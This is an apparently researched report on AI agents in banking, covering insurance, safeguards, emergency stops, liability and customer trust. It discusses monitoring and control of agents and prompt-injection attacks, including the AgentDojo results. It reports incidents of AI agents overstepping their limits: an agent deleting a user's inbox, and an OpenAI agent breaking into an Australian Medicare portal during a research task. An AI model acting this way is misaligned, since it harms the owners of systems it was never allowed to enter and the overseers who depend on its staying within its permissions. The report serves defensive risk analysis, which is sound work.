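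Cyber insurance is closer to what a bank needs. It typically covers lost business, recovery, investigations and legal costs after a security event. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most insurers are clarifying how this cover applies to AI instead of excluding it. Beazley, for example, has added wording on AI-related attacks to its cyber policy (Insurance Age, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*, 2026). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are moving to explicit AI cover while American ones concentrate on exclusions.

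Cyber insurance is difficult to apply to agents because they can cause losses without any security event. If a fraudster breaks into a bank's systems and takes over its payment-repair agent, the bank has a fairly ordinary cyber claim. If the agent picks the wrong account by itself, there is no attacker or unauthorised access, because the bank gave it permission to pay. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent working as designed as a "non-cyber event". Insurers are also discussing exclusions for failures in which one model causes losses at many companies at once, so a bank could lose its cover when other banks are least able to help.

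### What the prices reveal

Several companies now sell separate AI insurance policies. Some cover false outputs, breaches of intellectual property and models that perform worse than promised. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. The highest limit is less than 1% of the $6.3 billion that thieves took from Binance in October 2026.

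These ranges don't show which premium buys which limit, so they can't be turned into a failure rate. Suppose instead that an insurer charges £300,000 a year for £20 million of cover. Even with no other costs, it would lose money if it paid the full amount more than once every 67 years on average. The agent with rare, large losses would cost it £20 million every five and a half years on average, so a fair premium would be more than £3 million. To tell a safe agent from this one by testing alone, the insurer would need years of payments from an unchanged version of the model.

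Insurance claims data can't yet be used to estimate the risk. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. This shows that losses happen, but not how often, because one professional may have thousands of clients. The figure also leaves out how much the clients lost.

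Even a reported loss may be hard for insurers to learn from. The actuary James Li describes an agent called OpenClaw deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. Li says agents leave little record of what they did and may act differently the next time, so an insurer can't easily use one claim to price the next. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* adds that without independent tests of the models, insurers are pricing uncertainty instead of risk, and that their approaches have little in common.

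The best argument for insuring agents anyway is that insurers can reward safer ones. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that companies will adopt better controls to get lower premiums, and that good controls will then become standard practice. Kvist, of the agent insurer AIUC, similarly told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often insist on certain safeguards. Kvist has a product to sell, but other kinds of insurance have worked this way. The incentive depends on whether insurers can recognise a safer agent, though. They can check whether a bank has given its agent narrow permissions and has working backups much more easily than whether the agent's failure rate is 1 in 2 million or 1 in 20 million.

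Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to combine insurance with containment. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), it wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor has just raised $10 million, which wouldn't cover one of the £20 million losses in the example.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argues that insurance policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if the industry works together, including by collecting data on incidents. More data would help with ordinary mistakes, but many insured companies could still claim at once because they all rent the same model. GovAI suggests that governments may have to provide some of the cover for the most extreme losses, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure.

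## Which safeguards limit the damage, and which fail?

A bank can choose safeguards by whether they change the chance of a harmful action, how far its effects reach, how long it takes to notice, or whether it can be undone. This doesn't require knowing an agent's exact failure rate. For example, a lower spending limit reduces how much the bank could lose, whatever the rate is. The table applies nine safeguards to the invented payment-repair agent, which corrects and releases 10,000 payments a day.

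| Safeguard | What it mainly changes | What it misses | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum permissions | Chance and reach | A wrong choice among permitted accounts | Laboratory test |
| Spending and rate limits | Reach | Errors too small or slow to hit the limit | Expert judgement |
| Separation between systems | Reach | A model error present in every part | Theory, expert judgement |
| Gradual rollout | Reach | Rare errors | Expert judgement |
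| Monitoring | Time to notice | Payments released before the alert | Theory, simulation |
| Delayed execution | Ability to undo | Errors nobody notices during the delay | Expert judgement |
| Backups beyond the agent's reach | Ability to undo | Money already sent | Survey of ransomware victims |
| Emergency stop | Reach | Harm before the stop, backlog after it | Expert judgement |
| Second supplier | Length of an interruption | Errors both models make | Expert judgement |

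The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend most of these safeguards but don't report a measured effect for any of them. For safeguards marked "expert judgement" in the table, the evidence comes from engineering experience and accidents such as Knight Capital's.

### Permissions, limits and separation

The agencies want a central system to check an agent's authority at every request, because a permission that was right when the agent started may be wrong an hour later. They also recommend credentials that expire when the job is done. At the invented bank, a release could work like this:

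1. The agent asks to release one payment.
2. A separate program with fixed rules checks that the payment really failed, that the amount is unchanged and that the payee has used the account before.
3. If so, the program issues a credential that works for this payment only and expires within a minute.

Hidden instructions in a customer's email can't affect the program, because it never reads the email. But the agent can still pick the wrong one of a payee's old accounts. The bank also has to make sure that accounts the agent paid by mistake don't end up on the list of known accounts.

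*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) measured the effect of narrower permissions in simulated office, travel and banking tasks. Attacks using hidden instructions succeeded against an undefended agent about 58% of the time. The rate fell to about 7% when the agent had to choose the tools it needed before reading any outside material and lost access to the rest. However, in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the honest task were also enough for the attack. Payment repair is similar, because the agent must be able to change an account number and release the money, which is also what a thief wants to do.

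Limits on totals can help here. Suppose the bank lets the agent pay some new accounts by itself, normally about ten an hour, and limits these payments to 15 an hour. If the agent starts to misread the account format from the earlier example, about 21 more payments an hour will go to new accounts, all misdirected. The agent will hit the limit within half an hour, after about ten of these, whereas a clerk's random checks might let about 40 through. But a fault that misdirected three payments an hour would never hit the limit, and would use up the bank's tolerance of 100 in about 33 hours.

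A limit can also interrupt an agent that is making its own mistake worse. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent can follow one wrong decision with further actions based on it. If an agent kept restarting a struggling service, for example, a limit of two restarts before it has to call someone would contain the problem, whatever the agent's reasoning.

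Separation means giving systems different credentials and blocking most of the routes between them. The agencies advise keeping high-risk agents in their own domains and preventing them from changing the logs. The invented bank could run ten copies of its agent, each with access to a tenth of the payments. A thief who stole one copy's credentials could then reach only 1,000 payments a day. This split would not help with the misread format, because all ten copies use the same model.

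### Gradual rollout and monitoring

In a gradual rollout, the bank might give a new version of the agent 1% of the payments, or 100 a day. A clerk can check all of them in a little over three hours. The misread format would turn up about five times a day, so the clerk would probably find it on the first day. A fault that affects one payment in 100,000 would appear about once in 1,000 days of the trial, but once every ten days at full volume. A gradual rollout also requires the supplier to let the bank run both versions side by side.

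Monitoring has to be fast enough as well as accurate. Nagaraj and Lee express this as a condition:

time to detect + time to react < time until the harm reaches the limit

With the misread format, detection takes about two of the five hours before the bank reaches its limit, leaving less than three hours to stop the payments. If the only manager with the authority to stop them is asleep until morning, the bank will exceed its limit however good its checks are.

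Some improvements need few extra resources. Three monitors that each check once an hour leave an hour between checks if they all run together, but only 20 minutes if the bank spaces them evenly. Nagaraj and Lee show that even spacing shortens the longest unmonitored period but doesn't gather evidence any faster on average. They also advise monitoring what the agent attempts. If the release program blocks 200 payments in an hour, the bank's accounts will look normal, but the blocked attempts show that something is wrong. Adding monitors helps much less if they all read the same incomplete log.

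### Can monitoring reduce the risk of an irreversible action?

Nagaraj and Lee prove that it can't, given certain assumptions. If irreversible actions happen at random, at an average rate of *λ* a day, the chance of at least one in *T* days is:

1 − e^(−*λT*)

The earlier agent with rare, large losses causes one such loss per 20 million payments, so *λ* is 0.0005 and the chance of at least one in a year is 17%. The formula has no term for monitoring, so adding monitors does not change this chance. If the bank removes the agent's access to half the payments that could cause such a loss, the chance falls to about 9%.

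Like Nagaraj and Lee's proof about loss limits, this proof assumes that review cannot intercept the action. It treats the action as instantaneous and assumes that nothing monitors or staff do while the agent is running changes how often the action occurs. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, so what matters is whether the assumption fits a given system. Nagaraj and Lee call their loss-limit proof a claim about how a system is built, "to be defended per system, not a universal law".

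The result also covers only the chance of *at least one* irreversible action. That is the right measure if a single action would be a disaster, such as leaking every customer's records. For payments, a bank usually also cares how many go wrong. An alert that comes too late to recall the first misdirected payment can still prevent the next 50. Each of Knight Capital's trades was final, but stopping the router after a minute would still have avoided most of the loss.

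**Delayed payments.** Suppose the bank holds every payment to a new account for two hours. If someone notices the misread format in that time, the bank can cancel all the bad payments. If it takes three hours, the payments from the first hour, about 21, will already have gone out. The assumption fails here because the delay lets reviewers stop payments.

Nagaraj and Lee agree that a settlement delay changes the result, but they classify it as prevention because the bank builds it in beforehand. This makes "only prevention works" partly a matter of definition. If nobody checks the held payments, the delay prevents nothing, and all of them reach the wrong accounts two hours late. The delay and the monitoring are useful only together, which is a weaker conclusion than the theorem first seems to support.

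Delaying payments can also cause harm. British rules require most payments to arrive by the end of the next working day, and a bank can hold one for up to 72 hours longer only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A two-hour hold would usually fit within these limits, but on a Friday afternoon it could make a house purchase fall through.

**Deletions with backups.** Nagaraj and Lee list the deletion of a live database as irreversible, but that depends on the backups. PocketOS's deletion was irreversible for its Saturday customers because the host stored the backups in the volume that the agent deleted. Suppose instead that a bank copies its database every hour to a separate account, which the agent's credentials can't open and where nobody can delete a copy for 30 days. If staff have practised restoring the database and need four hours, the bank loses at most an hour of records and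 four hours of service. A bank with a 24-hour impact tolerance could accept that.

The same action can therefore be reversible at one bank and irreversible at another. Backups still can't undo a data leak, and they fail if an agent writes wrong account numbers into the records for six weeks before anyone notices, because by then every copy contains the errors.

Some evidence for keeping backups out of reach comes from attacks by criminals rather than AI agents. In 2024 the security company Sophos surveyed nearly 3,000 organisations that had suffered ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment. The median recovery cost was $3 million where the attackers had compromised the backups and $375,000 where they hadn't. Some of that gap probably reflects more skilful attackers, who would have done more damage anyway.

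Nagaraj and Lee's practical advice is sound even where the theorem doesn't strictly apply. They point out that trading firms check orders against a hard limit before the orders reach the exchange, because nobody can take back a completed trade. A bank that can't add a delay or a backup for an action should take away the AI system's permission to perform it.

### When stopping does harm

An emergency stop works only after someone notices a problem, and it can interrupt the service it is meant to protect. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares AI agents with older machines. Stopping an escalator is usually safe. Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the leak the operator wanted to avoid, so trained staff shut it down in a set order. Stopping one train holds up others across the network. Stopping a payment agent can cause both kinds of problem, because it may be halfway through a payment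 and other people are waiting for the money.

If the invented bank simply cuts the agent off, the agent may have released a payment without recording it, and a clerk may then send it again. A safer stop would go in this order:

1. Withdraw the agent's permission to release payments, so that no more money leaves.
2. Wait for the payment system to confirm or reject any release already under way.
3. Cancel half-finished edits and restore the original details.
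4. Give clerks the queue, with every payment marked as untouched, released or uncertain.
5. Save the logs, and require specified tests before anyone restarts the agent.

A *safe stopping state* is a condition in which nothing gets worse after an AI system is stopped, while people work out what happened. It requires accurate records and enough staff who can take over. For a large pump, it may mean keeping the pump running under a simple controller.

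The bank often doesn't need to stop the whole agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a range of responses, from slowing an agent down or pausing it to isolating it and finally shutting it down. If the bank paused the agent only for payments in the misread format, its 20 clerks would have 500 payments a day to repair. They can repair 1,600 a day, so they could continue for as long as necessary. If the bank stopped the whole agent, payments that failed after the first four and a half hours would miss the one-day limit. However, a partial pause requires staff to know which payments are affected, and until they do, a full stop may be better.

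The Singapore document also says that the controls should work outside the agent's own reasoning, and that whoever runs the agent's environment should halt the agent and, where necessary, reverse its effects. At the bank, someone therefore has to stop the agent and then try to recover the misdirected money.

Someone also has to decide to press the button. Perez describes how a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Bank staff might hesitate even longer because stopping the agent could delay thousands of payments. The bank can make the decision easier by setting a threshold in advance, such as five confirmed misdirected payments in an hour, and by promising not to punish false alarms.

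Laws give little detail on how to stop and restart AI systems. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it doesn't define a safe state or specify who may order the stop. Of the 40 laws and other governance documents Perez examined, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains when a system may restart.

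Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm from the AI Incident Database, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop would have been possible, agents and physical systems mostly lacked the technical means, while cases such as deepfakes and fraud mostly lacked anyone with clear legal authority. The 80% figure doesn't measure how well stops work or how much harm they would have prevented, and many of the incidents had little in common with an agent running inside a bank.

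There is little evidence about banks themselves. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. The 72% figure combines the ability to stop a model with the reporting of its failure, so the share of banks that couldn't stop a model may be lower.

### A second supplier, or something simpler

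An outside authority can also stop an agent by stopping the model it runs on. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez reports that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The public model returned worldwide on 1 July. It had been out for only three days when the order came, so few institutions can have depended on it. A similar order against an older model could leave many banks without their agents for weeks.

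A second supplier protects against this kind of interruption, provided the bank has tested its agent on that supplier's model and kept the results up to date. It protects much less against mistakes, because good models from different developers often make the same ones.

*Tolerating full cloud outages with Monzo Stand-in* (2025) describes a backup that Monzo, a British app-based bank, runs on Google's cloud while its main system runs on Amazon's. The main system has about 3,000 small programs and the backup has 18. Customers using the backup can still pay by card, withdraw cash, make transfers, see their balance and freeze a card, but not much else. Monzo wrote separate software for the backup because it reasoned that a bug in its own code was at least as likely to cause an outage as a failure at Amazon, and copying the same programs to a second cloud would have copied the bug too. One drawback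 is that the backup's data can lag slightly behind the main system's.

The payment-repair bank could do something similar without AI. A fixed-rule program could handle the easy repairs, such as filling in a missing bank code from the payee's last successful payment, and leave the rest to clerks. If it handled 60% of the repairs, the clerks would have 4,000 a day to make instead of 10,000. By the earlier formula, the bank could then keep within its one-day limit for 16 hours instead of four and a half. If the program handled 84%, the 20 clerks could keep up indefinitely.

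### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The six agencies advise organisations to avoid many of these problems by using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, because tools for securing agents have gaps, standards are immature and existing tests can miss critical problems. Until that changes, they want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

The drawback of this advice is that people have to do the agent's work. Without the agent, the invented bank would need 125 clerks instead of 20. At £40,000 a year each, the extra 105 would cost £4.2 million a year, and clerks would make mistakes too. In the earlier example of frequent, small losses, the agent's errors cost the bank an average of £10,000 a day. If a misdirected payment costs £5,000 whoever sends it, clerks would lose the bank the same amount by misdirecting two payments a day, or one in 5,000.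 If they misdirected one in 1,000, their errors would cost five times as much as the agent's. Manual work can also be slow, and late wages harm the people waiting for them.

These rates are invented, and the comparison covers only averages. An agent's mistake can still spread further than a clerk's. That is a good reason to limit the agent's reach, but it doesn't show that clerks are safer overall. A bank would have to measure its clerks' errors as carefully as the agent's, and a shadow run would let it do so.

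The agencies' guidance is also somewhat inconsistent. It acknowledges that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and it recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, but an organisation that followed the low-risk rule would rarely need that approval. The rule probably works best as a default, with organisations having to justify any exception.

Much depends on whether "low-risk" describes a whole job or a single permission. Payment repair as a whole is clearly not low-risk, but correcting a payment reference probably is. Paying a known account after a two-hour hold might be too, if someone checks the held payments. The agencies seem right to be cautious about letting an agent pay new accounts without review, and caution is even more justified for physical equipment, where a mistake can injure people. A complete ban looks too strict for the safer parts of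 payment repair. Dividing up the job is risky, though, because the manager who rates each part as low-risk may also be the one who gets the savings.

The agencies also suggest reducing or eliminating low-value processes instead of giving them to an agent. The invented bank could check account details when a customer first types them in. If that halved failed payments, it would halve the agent's chances to send money to the wrong account, and the 20 clerks could cope with an outage for more than twice as long.

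## Who answers for the harm, and how is trust lost?

Even a bank with good safeguards will eventually send money to the wrong account. Someone then has to bear the loss and explain it to the customer.

### One wrong payment, several contributors

Suppose a customer of the hypothetical bank that uses an AI agent to repair failed payments misspells a supplier's name, and a £12,500 payment fails. The outside directory returns an outdated bank code. A recent model update has made the agent more likely to accept near matches, and the bank lets it pay some new accounts without review. The agent sends the money to a stranger. The payment would have reached the supplier if any one of the customer, the directory, the model's developer or the bank had done better, so the question of who caused the loss has no single answer.

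The logs can show which records the agent read and which command it sent, but not why it chose one account over another. The bank should at least save the model version, the permissions and the exact text the agent read, so that it can test whether the error began with the update.

A customer usually can't see any of this. English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. That presumption helped the Post Office win convictions against hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls reported by its faulty Horizon accounting system.

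The people closest to an automated system can also be blamed for its failures, even when they had little control over it, as Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A clerk who approves 400 repairs a day could likewise be blamed for failures they had little control over.

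### Who pays the customer?

Customers can't sue an AI agent. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA's board, notes that AI systems have no legal personality under British law. In practice, the customer claims from the firm they dealt with, which then tries to recover the money from its suppliers.

For payments, the answer depends on whose agent made the mistake. In Britain, the usual position is roughly this:

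| What went wrong | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The bank's agent replaced a correct account number with a wrong one | The bank |
| The customer's own agent entered a wrong account number | The customer, though the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money |
| A thief used stolen login details | The bank, apart from up to £35, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| A fraudster tricked the customer into paying | The sending and receiving firms, half each |
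| A fraudster tricked the customer's agent into paying | Unsettled |

The fraud refund has a cap of £85,000. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that a similar rule for AI agents could expose payment firms to large total losses, because agents can authorise many payments quickly.

The best-known case of an AI system making a promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

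The case is well known, but its legal authority is limited because it came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal also found negligent misrepresentation, not a binding contract, so Moffatt won because he had reasonably relied on wrong information. A customer who persuades a chatbot to sell a car for a dollar would struggle to show reasonable reliance.

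Two weeks later, a court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service responsible after its software attached an insolvency-related notice to the wrong company. It didn't matter that no employee had been involved.

Responsibility is harder to assign when two programs make a contract with each other. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. Singapore's highest court ruled for the trader who had profited. The judges decided whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake by looking at what the programmer knew when writing the trading program. That test works for programs that follow fixed rules, but nobody writes an AI agent's individual decisions in advance.

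Suppliers often limit what they will pay if their product causes a loss. If the invented bank's contract caps the model supplier's liability at one year's fees of £200,000, and a fault costs the bank £500,000, the bank bears at least £300,000 even if the supplier was entirely at fault. Customers or other outsiders may be able to sue a supplier directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the company whose software had screened applications for employers. The judge did not decide whether the claim was right.

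New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not purely financial losses. They would therefore help someone injured by a faulty AI-controlled crane, but not someone whose payment was misdirected.

Service interruptions can cost a bank much more than refunds. When the British bank TSB moved to a new computer system in 2018, many customers couldn't use their accounts. TSB paid £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators fined it £48.65 million. The PRA also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for inadequate supervision of the supplier. AI played no part, but according to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA also holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for their AI systems, including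 agents, even if a third party supplied them.

### Whose agent is this?

A bank that receives an instruction from a customer's agent needs to know who operates the agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. Mills found that Britain doesn't define agent identity, require agents to verify themselves or keep a register of their operators. A bank therefore can't reliably distinguish a customer's agent from an impersonator.

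Delegated authority is the other gap. Payment rules assume that a customer approves a transaction when it happens, but an agent may act weeks after receiving its instructions. The bank then has to check that the customer's mandate is still valid and covers the action. Mills recommends common standards for such mandates, preferably as part of open finance, the FCA's project for sharing customers' financial data. But open finance may develop more slowly than agents do. Meanwhile, card networks and technology companies are building their own, incompatible standards.

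In March 2026 the FCA said it would consider whether agent payments need new rules (Payment Expert, 2026). By October it was planning a framework for agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In its November guidance, it told firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, check its permissions and help customers when something goes wrong. Albu reports that firms should also consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, given the liabilities.

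A framework like this would make it easier to establish who should pay, but a fraudster could still manipulate an agent within its mandate.

Bank of America will limit AI agents' access to deposits until it has procedures for establishing who is liable, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Citigroup lets customers share read-only data with certain providers. Liability is a real concern, but the banks also have another motive, as they have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

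The newsletter writer Beliūnas (2026) argues in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that customers who share a password with an AI agent may have to bear the loss under Regulation E, an American rule. The rule generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the login to the person who made it, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is unclear whether an AI agent, or the company behind it, counts as such a person.

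A customer's permission may not be enough to let an AI agent use the customer's account. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of customers' Amazon accounts, reasoning that Amazon hadn't agreed to the access, even though the customers had. An appeals court then put the order on hold.

### Measuring trust

"Trust" is vague, so an institution needs to define it by what customers do. TSB had about 5.2 million customers before its 2018 failure. It received 225,492 complaints, or about four for every 100 customers, while around 80,000 customers, or 1.5%, switched to another bank that year. Complaints therefore suggest a much bigger loss of trust than departures do. Neither measure is exact, since some customers stay only because switching is a nuisance and others would have left anyway.

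A comparison group helps with the second problem. If 6% of customers who suffered a misdirected payment close their accounts within a year, compared with 4% of similar customers who didn't, the error probably drove away about 2% of the affected customers. A bank could compare deposits in the same way.

Willingness to delegate is a different measure, since someone may trust a bank but not its agent. The survey for Mills covered 5,026 British bank customers in April 2026. It found that 36% would use AI that assists them, 30% AI that acts with their permission, and 20% AI that acts by itself within goals they had set. Asked what would make them more willing, 32% chose clear protection if something goes wrong, the most common answer.

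These are intentions, not behaviour, and some may rest on a misunderstanding. Only 40% knew they would have no formal route to compensation after bad financial advice from a general-purpose AI service. Some of the others may lose trust in AI when they find out.

### Do people forgive machines?

Experiments on how people react to machine errors seem to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who saw a statistical model make forecasting mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. But in *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that people judged a company less harshly when an algorithm caused the harm than when an employee did, because they held the algorithm less responsible.

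Both findings could be true at the same bank, because one study measured whether people would keep using the algorithm and the other measured what they thought of the company. Customers might forgive the bank for a misdirected payment but insist that a clerk handle the next one. The bank might not get much forgiveness, though, because people were less lenient when the algorithm used machine learning, seemed human or interacted with customers.

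AI errors can also damage trust in unrelated systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people who read about an AI error in a government service expected other AI systems to fail too. Readers were less inclined to expect the same of other employees when an employee had made the error.

Compensation has better evidence behind it than apology. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (2022), Halperin and colleagues tested responses to late Uber trips on 1.5 million customers. A $5 coupon increased later spending, while an apology alone did little, and repeated apologies could backfire. A late taxi is a much smaller problem than missing wages, but the experiment has the advantage of measuring customers' actual spending rather than relying on what they said.

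Explanations also seem to have limits. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a simulated warehouse robot that made three mistakes. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore their trust.

There is less evidence on human contact. Choi, Mattila and Bolton (2021), in *To Err Is Human(-oid)*, found that a human employee could reduce customers' dissatisfaction after a service robot handled a failure badly. Giving people some control may work better than reassuring them. In a later study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. For the payment-repair bank, the best response is probably to refund the money immediately, have a person phone the customer, and let customers opt out of automatic repairs.

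### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way to run its own instructions on the portal's server.

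The direct harm seems to have been small. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. That is OpenAI's own assessment, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also called the direct effects minor.

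The late notice is a separate harm. In Australian time, the dates were:

| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Staff first see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Staff confirm the security flaw | 15 September | 88 |

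OpenAI may not have known for the first 54 days, but it did know for the next 29, while the agency still couldn't fix a flaw that anyone else could have used. The delay also made it harder for the agency to check OpenAI's account independently, since organisations often keep detailed server logs for only a few months.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

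Much of the political damage seems to have come from OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised the company's response. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the case strengthened its argument for an AI safety law in 2027. An earlier warning would have removed the most obvious reason to suspect OpenAI of hiding the breach, though it wouldn't have excused the breach itself.

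### Who has to report an incident?

Most reporting duties fall on the institution that suffers an incident, not on the company whose AI system caused it:

| Rules | Who reports | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU's DORA | Financial firm | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |
| US banking rule | Bank | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has occurred |
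| Australia's critical infrastructure law | Operator | 12 hours for a significant impact, otherwise 72 |
| California's frontier AI law | AI developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | AI developer | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

If an outside agent had broken into a European bank in the same way, DORA would not have required the bank to report the breach during the first 83 days, because the reporting deadline would have started only when the bank learned of it. It is also unclear whether the rules for developers would have closed this gap. California's law mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The EU code might cover such a breach, but the developer would report it to European authorities, not to an Australian agency.

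Requiring developers to warn the victim directly would be more useful. OpenAI's wish to investigate first isn't a strong objection, because DORA already has firms report in stages. A firm sends a brief first notice, a fuller report within 72 hours of that notice, and a final one about a month later. OpenAI could have told Services Australia about the flaw in August and supplied the details later.

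If the payment-repair agent caused the harm itself, the bank would have to report it. British firms must tell the FCA immediately about anything that could seriously damage their reputation, or that could both affect their ability to serve customers and cause those customers serious harm. A bank that waits to find out why its agent misdirected 100 payments may therefore break the rules, even if it has already refunded everyone.

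### Blaming AI by mistake

The public can also blame AI for failures it didn't cause, as many people did during the American flight stoppage. When a Tesla crashed in Texas in 2021, killing two men, local officials said nobody had been in the driver's seat, and many reports pointed to the car's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. Nearly two years later, federal investigators concluded that the owner had been driving and attributed the crash to excessive speed and impairment from alcohol and medication.

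A mistake like this can lead an institution to switch off a working system and leave the real fault unfixed. It can also help whoever was responsible. If customers forgive an algorithm more readily than an employee, a bank has a reason to call a badly tested update an "AI error". Amazon had the opposite incentive when it blamed "user error" for its December outage, because it sells the AI tool involved.

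An institution with good evidence that AI wasn't the cause should publish it early. An institution without such evidence should wait, because a denial that later proves wrong would probably damage trust more than saying for a few days that nobody knows the cause yet.
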